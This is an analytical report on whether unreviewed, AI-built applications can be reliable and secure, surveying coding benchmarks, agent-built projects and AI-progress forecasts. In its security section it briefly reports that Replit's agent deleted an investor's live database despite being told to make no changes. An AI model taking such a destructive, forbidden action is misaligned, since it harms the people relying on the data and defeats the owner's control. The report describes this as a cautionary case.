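An unreviewed application is one whose code nobody reads before people start using it. Its owner may still describe what it should do, click through the result and ask for changes. This is the strict sense of "vibe coding", a phrase that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025. Michels and colleagues, who reviewed the research in August 2026, use the programmer Simon Willison's definition, which excludes code that a developer has reviewed, tested and understood, even if a model wrote every line.

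Doing without review is safe only if the application meets four conditions, which the password-reset page can illustrate:

- It does what the owner meant. An agent might build a page that emails people a new password, when the owner wanted a link for choosing one.
- It works correctly. The link arrives, opens the right page and expires on time.
- It is secure. A stranger can't use the page to get into an account or to find out who has one.
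- It stays maintainable. A person or an agent can add sign-in by phone next year without breaking it.

How much each condition matters depends on the application. A prototype only has to show an idea to a few people for a few weeks, so it can be insecure and badly organised as long as it contains no real data. An internal tool, such as one for approving purchase requests, has known users who will notice and report most mistakes, but it may stay in use for years. A service that holds customers' data has to meet all four conditions, because strangers will probe it for weaknesses and the people harmed by a leak had no say in whether anyone reviewed the code.

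### Why reliability is harder than ability

As the first section showed, small failure rates add up. An agent that gets each of 50 independent features right 99% of the time has a 61% chance of getting them all right, and at 99.9% the chance is 95%. A time horizon measured at 50% or 80% success gives almost no evidence of whether a model has reached 99% or 99.9%.

Tests can close much of this gap. Suppose an agent keeps trying until its tests pass. If p is the chance that an attempt is right and c is the share of wrong attempts that the tests catch, the chance that the accepted version is right is:

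r = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

With p at 99% and c at 90%, r is 99.9%, which raises the chance of 50 correct features from 61% to 95%. A weaker agent, with p at 90%, would have almost no chance of getting all 50 right without tests. Its chance would be 58% with tests that catch 90% of its mistakes and 95% with tests that catch 99%. On these assumptions, cutting the share of mistakes that the tests miss to a tenth helps as much as cutting the agent's mistakes to a tenth.

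The formula assumes that tests never reject good code, that each retry's chance of success doesn't depend on earlier attempts, and that features fail independently. The last two assumptions are clearly too generous.

Kryukov and Petrov (2026) test models on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites, running each task three times. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs and completed 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. The remaining task accounts for three of its five failures. If failures fell at random, the chance of at least one task failing all three times would be only about 1%. Retrying would probably fix the other two failures, but not the three on that task.

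### Features that depend on each other

Features also fail together because later ones build on earlier ones. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having 14 models build 32 web applications, each through ten successive requests. The first request created the application and the other nine added features modelled on real websites. After each addition, a second AI opened the application in a browser and ran five tests. Three covered the new feature, one checked that it worked with an earlier feature, and one repeated a test of something older. The coding agents never saw the results.

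The researchers assumed that users give up once any result falls below their tolerance, and averaged over every possible level of tolerance. For an application with ten requests, this works out as:

Grade = (a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + … + a₁₀m₁₀) / 10

Here a is the score on a request, from 0 to 1, and m is the lowest score on any earlier request (1 for the first). An agent that scores 0.5 on the second request and 1 on all the others gets a grade of 0.55, because the early mistake halves the value of every later score.

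Claude Fable 5 completely failed only 8.4% of its tests and had the highest grade, but that grade was only 0.694. It scored 0.63 on tests that combined a new feature with an old one, compared with 0.68 on new features alone. All eight models in that comparison scored lower on the combined tests. Among the last three requests, scores were lower when the new feature depended on more of the earlier features.

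Applications also crashed more often as they grew, even though the code nearly always built successfully. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the four models whose mistakes the researchers classified, often gave each page its own copy of the data, so a record added on one page never appeared on another. Someone reading the code would probably notice this quickly, but a user might not find out until several more features had been added. Applications built by Fable 5 rarely crashed, and their faults were more often wrong styling or wrong values, which are more serious in something like an invoice total.

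### Copying a program without seeing its code

*MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with METR, tests whether an agent can rebuild an existing program from its behaviour. The 25 programs include compression tools, interpreters and software for biologists. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read, and it has no internet access. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including about a third that the agent never sees.

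Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a program with more than 40 commands for working with evolutionary trees. Epoch estimates that the job would take a person two to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions failed one test, on a rarely used command for editing date labels, so gotree doesn't strictly count as solved. A single run on another program took 19 days and cost $2,600, with nobody intervening.

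The programs are public, so the models may have seen their source code in training. Epoch AI screened for this. Models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on others they seemed to remember, so memory probably doesn't explain most of the successes, though it may explain some.

The original program is also an unusually good specification. An agent can find out what should happen when a file is empty by running the original on an empty file, but a company with a new idea for a product has nothing to run. Even with an original to copy, the agent needs to know which behaviour counts. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* criticises a similar benchmark, on which every leading model does very badly, and concludes that nobody could pass it because the agents see none of the tests.

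### Building from a written description

In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave agents only a written specification and an empty folder, without the original program. The 186 projects, based on public code in 11 programming languages, include parsers, database tools and networking software. Agents had four hours, worked offline and succeeded only if their project passed every hidden test.

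Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 67.7% of the projects, and Fable 5 completed 65.3%. Opus 4.6, released five months before Opus 5, completed 22.6%, though it ran at a lower effort setting. A typical project has 38 hidden tests, so if failures were independent, a 67.7% completion rate would mean Opus 5 passes each test about 99% of the time. That completion rate is close to the 61% in the example above.

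The researchers, who work at Meta, also measured how much of the agents' code matched the original. More than half of Opus 5's code matched on 25 projects, and its success rate on those was 9.6 points higher than on the rest. This raised its overall score by only a little over one point. Fable 5 had memorized even more projects but did no better on them.

These specifications are far more careful than most customers' requests. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) used descriptions of applications such as a habit tracker, a parking reservation service and a purchase approval tool, written for people who don't program. The agents had up to five hours and had to use a specified set of web tools. They also had test versions of a payment service and an email server. A browser agent then tried each application as a user would, for example by creating an account, writing a post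 and signing out.

In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 61.8% of the tests. By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 83.5%, according to the current leaderboard, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026). The real improvement is probably larger, because in November Vals began requiring every step of a test to succeed, instead of 90% of them, and all models' scores fell. Good results have also become cheap. GPT-6.2 Sol passed 79.5% at $3.23 per application, and the much smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 74.6% for 58 cents. The test set has only 50 applications, so a gap of four or five points between two models could be luck.

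Vals says that no model consistently produces applications that pass every test. The March version had about 9.5 tests per application. If Fable 5.2's failures fell at random, only about 18% of its applications would be free of faults. If they were all concentrated in a few applications that didn't work at all, the share would be 84%. The actual share is somewhere between, and where it falls matters to a buyer because an application that plainly doesn't work is less dangerous than one with a single hidden fault.

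### Projects built by teams of agents

Larger projects need several agents at once. In February 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 of them write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents worked through almost 2,000 Claude Code sessions without active supervision, and that the compiler could build Linux for three types of processor.

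However, it relied on GCC, the standard free compiler, for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiled ran slower than those GCC produces with optimisations switched off. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before, much as in EvoWeb. That suggests the code was becoming hard to maintain even for the agents that wrote it.

In August, Anthropic used agents on a project more than a hundred times as large, rewriting Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than two. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform that the agents used, puts the Lean proof at 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines, more than five times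 the size of Lean's main library.

The platform, Prove2Me, stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, so one agent can rely on a statement while another is still proving it. Agents can also search plain-English descriptions for results to reuse. Anthropic says the run used about six billion output tokens from an internal model roughly as capable as Fable 5.1. At Fable 5.1's price, that output alone would have cost about $300,000.

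Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof took about 11 days, depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no steps unproved. A reader can trust the proof without reading its 13 million lines, as long as they trust Lean's checker and confirm that the final statement, which is a line or two long, is Fermat's theorem.

According to TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has funding to formalise the same theorem by hand, stresses that this is not new mathematics. The agents knew what they had to prove and had a published proof to follow.

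The table compares these projects. The costs for E2E-SWE and the Fermat proof are estimates that count only output tokens at list prices.

| Project | Size | Cost | What people supplied | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of gotree, by Claude Opus 4.7 | 16,000 lines in the original | $251 and 14 hours | A working original, its documentation and sample tests | One of 2,001 tests failed |
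| E2E-SWE projects, by Claude Opus 5 | 7,400 lines in a typical original | About $7 each | An audited specification of about 3,000 words | 32% failed at least one test |
| Vibe Code Bench applications, by Claude Fable 5.2 | About ten user tests each | $22 and 41 minutes each | A description of less than a page | 16% of tests failed |
| C compiler, by 16 agents | 100,000 lines | $20,000 | Tests, and GCC for comparison | Slow output, and some reliance on GCC |
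| Fermat's Last Theorem, by dozens of agents | 13 million lines | About $300,000 | The theorem, a published proof and Prove2Me | None in the logic |

The largest project has the fewest known faults and the most exact definition of success. The web applications are much smaller, but their descriptions leave far more unspecified.

### Security when nobody reads the code

None of the tests in the table measures whether a stranger could break into an application. Vibe Code Bench checks that a customer can sign up, pay and get an email, but an application could pass those checks and still show one customer's orders to another. Vals AI lets visitors to its website try a social network that several models built, but it warns them not to enter sensitive personal data or reuse a password, and it guarantees neither security nor functionality.

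The best-known evidence about real products comes from 2025, when an employee of Replit, which sells an AI application builder, scanned 1,645 applications made with its competitor Lovable. In 170 of them, anyone could read data such as users' names and email addresses, because the database lacked proper access rules. The applications looked normal to their owners. Replit had a commercial interest in the result, but other people could repeat the check, and the fault is easy to describe and fix.

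The security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 coding tasks the same year and found a known type of security flaw in 45% of the results. Newer models wrote code that worked better but was no more secure. Veracode sells security testing, and it chose tasks where a flaw was possible, so the 45% figure doesn't apply to all AI-written code. The models are long out of date, and current agents may do better, especially if asked to look for flaws.

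That summer, Replit's agent deleted the live database of the investor Jason Lemkin, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. He later recovered the data, and Replit separated test databases from live ones. The agent needed tighter limits on what it could do, since reading the application's code would not have prevented the deletion.

Michels and colleagues also document security failures in deployed applications, worsening code quality and some loss of skill among developers. Their review doesn't show how common these problems are, because they stopped collecting cases once they had established a pattern. Of their 123 sources, 15 are peer-reviewed papers. They also describe how some open-source projects, whose maintainers have to maintain whatever code they accept, have responded. Linux requires contributors to label AI-assisted code, and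 Rust has banned vibe-coded contributions.

Small failure rates do more harm when the failures are security flaws, because an attacker can target the weak page repeatedly. If each of an application's 50 features has a 99.9% chance of being secure, about one such application in 20 will still have a security flaw. A company that runs a single application might accept that risk, but a platform that hosts 100,000 of them would have about 5,000 with a flaw.

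### Can tests, proofs and other agents replace review?

Programmers already trust much code that they never read. Hardly anyone inspects a compiler's output, because decades of use and testing have shown that it is nearly always right. On this view, reading code is just one way to gain confidence in it, and not a very good one, because reviewers are slow and miss things. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, unreviewed changes multiplied without a visible rise in reversals. Companies should therefore stop reading code if tests, proofs and other agents can provide the same confidence for less.

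Tran and colleagues found that models that tested their own applications in a browser while building them scored much higher, with a correlation of 0.72 across models. Better models may test more, so this doesn't prove that testing caused the higher scores. But the finding fits the formula above, and agents in MirrorCode could also run the visible tests as often as they liked.

Proofs are better suited to Fermat's Last Theorem than to ordinary software. For an application, a proof could show that no customer can ever read another customer's records, or that a password reset link works only once, but not that a page is easy to understand. The proof would also depend on assumptions about the outside world, such as how the email provider behaves when a message bounces.

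The evidence on using agents as reviewers is mixed. In EvoWeb, swapping the AI judge for one from another company changed the order of only two or three of 28 pairs of models, and no judge favoured models from its own family. But Tran and colleagues found that AI evaluators agreed on 32% to 94% of individual steps, depending on which two were compared. Vals has since added a second model to check each reported failure, because the testing agent sometimes caused the failure itself.

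Those judges also had written tests to follow, whereas a reviewer of unread code has to notice problems that nobody listed. If tests miss 10% of faults and an AI reviewer independently misses 10%, only 1% get past both. If the reviewer tends to miss the same faults as the tests, the share that gets past both could stay close to 10%.

The main objection is that all three substitutes check the code against a statement of what it should do, and somebody has to make sure that statement is right. Good specifications are hard to write. Ding and colleagues had software engineers write specifications with AI help, then put each one through several rounds of auditing. Even so, an AI judge blamed the task itself for at least one failure in 3.9% of attempts, and correcting for this would have changed the result in 2.2%. Product managers and an AI audit had checked the tests in Vibe Code Bench, yet in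 November Vals found steps in them that were impossible or ambiguous.

An ordinary customer will do much worse than that, mostly by leaving out requirements. Few people who ask for a password-reset page would think to specify that it must not reply "no such account", so tests based only on their request would not check for that reply.

I think the objection is right but weaker than it sounds, because checking a specification is much less work than checking the code. A typical specification in E2E-SWE is about 3,000 words, which a person can read in 15 minutes, while the original project has over 7,000 lines of code. Many requirements are also the same for every application that stores personal data, so one expert could write the rules on passwords, payments and access once, and thousands of owners could reuse them. For example, a platform could by default require the database rule that was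 missing from the Lovable applications.

The owner would still have to decide what the product is for and check that the agent had understood. For a prototype or a simple internal tool, a week of use may be enough to check this. For a service that holds customers' data, someone who understands security would also have to read the access rules and try to break in, even if nobody read the rest of the code. None of these benchmarks tests this kind of limited checking.

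## Forecasts of when unreviewed applications will be reliable

None of the best-known AI forecasts gives a date for reliable applications that nobody reviews. Forecasters predict other things, such as how long a task AI can complete, how much code it will write, or when it will take over research at AI companies. If METR's task-length trend continues, AI will reach a 50% chance of success on a 500-hour software project between late 2027 and late 2028. It would reach a 99% chance in the early 2030s, but nobody has the data to estimate that date properly.

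### The arithmetic behind most forecasts

Most forecasts of coding ability assume that the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, d is the doubling time and H(t) is the horizon t months later. The time until the horizon reaches a certain length is the number of doublings needed multiplied by d.

Suppose an application would take one skilled person 500 hours, or about three months. METR's latest horizon is about 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Reaching 500 hours would take 3.64 more doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the latest estimate, it reaches 500 hours after 13 months, in October 2027. If it doubles every seven months, as METR estimated in 2025, it reaches 500 hours after just over 25 months, in October 2028.

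An error in the starting horizon matters less than an error in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler found that METR's horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings. An error that size would move the forecast date by about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one, while switching from one rate to the other moves it by a year.

### Raising the success rate to 80% or 99%

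A 50% chance of success is a low standard for software that nobody will check. For GPT-5 and o3, the 50% horizon was about five times as long as the 80% horizon. If that ratio still holds, GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is about eight hours, and reaching 500 hours takes six doublings instead of 3.64. The higher standard adds about eight months to the forecast at the fast rate and 16 months at the slow one.

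The last row of the table extends the same curve to 99%, far beyond the data behind it.

| Success rate | Horizon in September 2026 | Doublings to 500 hours | Date if d = 3.6 months | Date if d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 3.6 | October 2027 | October 2028 |
| 80% | About 8 hours | 6.0 | June 2028 | February 2030 |
| 99% | About 12 minutes | 11.3 | January 2030 | April 2033 |

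The dates in that row depend on the shape of the curve, which may be different for long tasks. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a machine-written summary of a 2026 forecast, covers software tasks that are easy to check. The forecaster expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on such tasks even when they take people years, but 90% of the time only on tasks that take hours or days. If "years" means 2,000 hours and "days" means 20 hours, the horizon is 100 times shorter at 90% success than at 50%, compared with about 13 times shorter on the curve in the table. With the flatter curve, the 99% date at the fast rate would move from early 2030 to late 2031.

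Measuring the 99% horizon directly would be expensive. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 80% of the time, a tester needs to see it succeed on 14 out of 14 separate tasks. For a 99% success rate at the same confidence, it must succeed on 299 out of 299. If each task takes a person 500 hours, timing one person on each would take about 150,000 hours, or 75 working years. At $80 an hour, that would cost about $12 million, not including the cost of running the agent.

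The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. In a suite of 228 tasks, like METR's, three faulty ones could keep even a flawless agent below a 99% success rate. Even on E2E-SWE, whose specifications were audited, faulty tasks may have changed 2.2% of results.

### Extrapolating from whole applications

Benchmarks that require a whole application give a more direct but cruder trend. On Vibe Code Bench, the best model's failure rate fell from 38.2% of the tests in March 2026 to 16.5% in early December, halving about every seven and a half months. If that continued, the best model would fail 1% of the tests in mid-2029 and 0.1% in mid-2031.

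Two scores are a weak basis for a five-year forecast. Actual improvement is probably faster than the measured rate, because the testers made the scoring stricter in November. But ambiguous tests could stop the failure rate from ever reaching 0.1%, and the tests don't cover security, so even an application with a perfect score could be insecure.

Failures fell faster where agents had a detailed specification. On E2E-SWE, Claude Opus 4.6 failed 77.4% of projects and Claude Opus 5, released five months later, failed 32.3%. At that pace the failure rate halves about every four months, although the older model ran at a lower effort setting. The comparison suggests that clearly specified software will become reliable well before software built from a customer's one-page description.

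### Amodei's forecast about 90% of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. The first deadline passed in September 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed.

AI's share reached about 90% by April 2026 at the company that had told its engineers to double their output, but it was a little more than half across DX's customers that spring. Amodei's forecast was therefore about seven months too early for one unusually keen company, and further off for the industry.

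The forecast was about how much developers would use AI, so even if it had come true on time, people could still have been reading every line of code.

### AI 2027 and its successors

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, both during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July.

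They calculated that if progress continues at a constant 65% of the scenario's speed, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At a constant 75%, it would run from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028.

AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Then, in April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

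That definition compares AI with people but doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. A company might prefer AI engineers to human ones and still need someone to check the access rules on a customer database.

The group also had trouble deciding what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. In April it cut the 80% horizon it thought necessary from three years of work to one, a difference of 1.6 doublings, or just under six months at the fast rate. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that any finite horizon was the right threshold. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They track how quickly the uplift minus one doubles, so an increase from 1.5 to 2 counts as one doubling.

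The biggest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

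They reached the 2027 date by several methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend software uplift per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
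| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's latest findings | February 2027 |

Several of the rows depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The second row also relies on people's estimates of their own speed, and developers' estimates of this kind were badly wrong in METR's first trial.

The last row has a different weakness. In August, even the group's most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR then reported in November. The group kept the few runs that had predicted it and discarded the rest. That is reasonable if the model is basically sound, but such a large surprise is also a reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and reached no strong conclusion.

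### Cotra's forecast and its correction

Ajeya Cotra's forecast can be checked against the formula. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. The longest horizon measured by then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. She said the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she raised her estimate because recent progress looked faster.

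Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. In March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

Most of the change came from a shorter doubling time. Going from five hours in November 2025 to 24 hours at the end of 2026 requires a doubling about every six months. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 hours by the same date requires one about every three and a half months, almost exactly METR's November estimate.

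METR measured a 40-hour horizon for GPT-6 Astra, which was already at the upper end of Cotra's January range with almost four months of the year left. At the fast rate, the horizon would be about 85 hours by the end of December. So her correction was probably much more accurate than her original forecast, although the new measurement uses a different mix of tasks.

### Forecasts that expected longer

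Some forecasters expected slower progress for reasons that were sound at the time. In August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 came out, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028 "seems unlikely". GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, by then would have required the horizon to double every 100 days. Greenblatt estimated that it was doubling around every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024.

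On the current trend, the date he called "unlikely" has become the central estimate. Going from eight hours in September 2026 to a month requires 4.4 doublings. At the fast rate, that would take about 16 months, until around the start of 2028. At the slow rate, it would take until early 2029.

The 2026 forecast in the machine-written summary is also slower than the AI Futures Project's. It gives an 11% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2026, 27% by the end of 2027 and 39% by the end of 2028, with a median in mid-2031. The forecaster had already raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to about 30%.

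The longest of these forecasts comes from METR itself. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026 by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, presents a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model. It gives late 2032 as the median date for AI to automate more than 99% of AI research and development, if computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates. Kwa chose conservative assumptions. The 99% is the share of the work that AI would do, not the chance that it would do any particular job correctly.

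### Who was too slow, and by how much

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "in six months" as six to 18 months.

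Amodei's forecast about code was too early even under that rule. Eighteen months from March 2025 ended in September 2026, and no industry-wide figure had reached 90% by then.

Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel that asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. The answer to each question is a number, as the table shows.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
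| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours, for most forecasters | Passed in April 2026 |
| Score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026 | 23% from Todd, well above the average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% from Todd, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion, from superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
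| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4%, for most forecasters | 5.7% |

The panel's forecasts were eight months too late for the 80% horizon and more than a year too late for LiveCodeBench Pro. Todd says he missed partly because he was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends, and the fast one continued.

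He also thinks he misread benchmark scores, because a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a gain in ability as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects the next gain to be another two points will greatly underestimate progress.

Not all forecasts were too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a survey about benchmark scores for the end of 2025 were mostly good. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They were also fairly close on SWE-bench Verified. Their one large miss was on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, where they expected 62% and the best model scored 82%. One-year forecasts have less room to go wrong than Todd's, some of which ran to 2030.

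AI optimists look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger, where only one of the five forecasts settled by September came true. The correct one was that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest with checkable answers. Three of the four wrong forecasts were about AI taking over real work, including predictions that radiologists would become obsolete and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, so it tends to collect extreme ones.

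Todd's results show that forecasters badly underestimated benchmark scores but were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

### What each forecast measures

The table sorts the named forecasts by whether they concern AI's ability, its reliability or its actual use.

| Forecast | Made | Prediction | Concerns | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within six months | Use | Missed |
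| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Full coding automation in 2027 | Ability | About 75% of the predicted pace by July |
| Greenblatt | August 2025 | 80% success on month-long tasks by 2028 is unlikely | Ability, with modest reliability | Open, but now in doubt |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | Ability | Too low |
| METR | February 2026 | More than 99% of AI research automated in late 2032 | Ability | Open |
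| Cotra, corrected | March 2026 | 50% horizon above 100 hours at the end of 2026 | Ability | Open |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Ability | Open |

Neither these forecasts nor LEAP's questions set a success rate above 80% or cover security. A forecasting question about unreviewed applications would need a rule for settling it. For instance, a company could build 300 applications without anyone reading the code, then pay security experts to attack them for six months. Forecasters would predict when at least 297 of the applications would come through without a serious fault.

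### Why progress could speed up

Small changes in the rate of progress matter more for distant goals than for near ones. If every doubling took 3.6 months, the 50% horizon would reach 500 hours after about 13 months, and the 99% horizon on the table's curve would reach it after about 41. If each doubling after the first took 10% less time than the one before, those times would fall to about 11 and 25 months. If each took 10% longer instead, they would rise to about 15 and 70 months.

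The main reason to expect a speed-up is that AI is now helping to build better AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes an 11-week study of Anthropic by a small METR team, which interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staffing, computing power, employee surveys and performance data for released and unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

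The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Lifland and colleagues translate the central estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is consistent with 80% of one doubling (2^0.8 = 1.74). The same calculation gives 1.3 for the lower estimate of 1.4.

Anthropic's redactions also stop outsiders from checking much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the information could help competitors, and adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that it applies only to well-defined tasks.

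METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) argues from this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, could be less than a year away if the trend simply continues. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

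The extrapolations above may already include some of this effect. METR's 3.6-month doubling time comes partly from models that companies built with AI's help, so halving it to account for the speed-up at Anthropic would count the same improvement twice.

### Why progress could slow down

People who expect a slowdown usually cite limits on computing power. Computing power has grown three- to fourfold a year, but companies cannot keep increasing their spending at that rate for much longer, because it would reach trillions of dollars within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect both computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which would slow progress, not counting any help from AI. One forecast had the doubling time returning to seven months by the end of 2026, but METR's November estimate shows no sign of this yet.

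Developers can also run out of goals that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success takes a long time to confirm, according to Newsroom America. A model can't practise thousands of times a day on a question that takes a year to settle, such as whether code is easy to maintain.

If this is right, different aspects of an unreviewed application will become reliable at different times. AI's ability to build working features should improve at roughly the benchmark rate, but its ability to choose sensible behaviour for cases the owner never mentioned, and to keep code maintainable, could improve much more slowly. The gap Naam found between benchmark horizons and those inside OpenAI and Google fits this explanation, although differences in measurement could account for much of it.

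AI might overcome the limit by getting better at judging work that can't be checked automatically. METR's November tests of models' judgement showed little sign of this, and Kinniment and colleagues say the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Forecasters may therefore have worse data about this kind of work just as it becomes the main thing they need to predict.

### Whether organisations set the pace

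Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effect on society more than the speed at which its abilities improve. They call advanced AI transformative but criticise the idea that superintelligence will simply remove these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

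The longer review queues at software companies, and the lack of a clear rise in finished projects, give this argument some support. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, agrees with Kapoor and colleagues and applies the point to companies in general. He argues that approval chains, procurement rules and risk frameworks now hold most organisations back more than the technology does. Some of these rules exist for good reasons and others only out of habit, so managers have to work out which is which. He acknowledges that organisations changing their rules quickly may remove controls they later wish they had kept, but argues that doing nothing is also risky because employees will use the tools anyway.

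Mowshowitz's case supports the opposite conclusion, but much of the disagreement comes from considering different kinds of organization. METR looked for bottlenecks inside an AI company, whose staff can change their own methods quickly and use their own models before anyone else. Kapoor and colleagues write about hospitals, governments and ordinary businesses. AI research could speed up a great deal while a bank still took a year to approve an unreviewed application.

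Their argument works less well for people who don't need anyone's approval. Someone building a booking site at home can describe it to an agent and put it online the same evening, however often the agent fails. The owners of the Lovable applications that exposed users' data did roughly that. Some companies have also started to skip review without waiting for better evidence, including the one with the output target, which skipped it for about a third of its pull requests.
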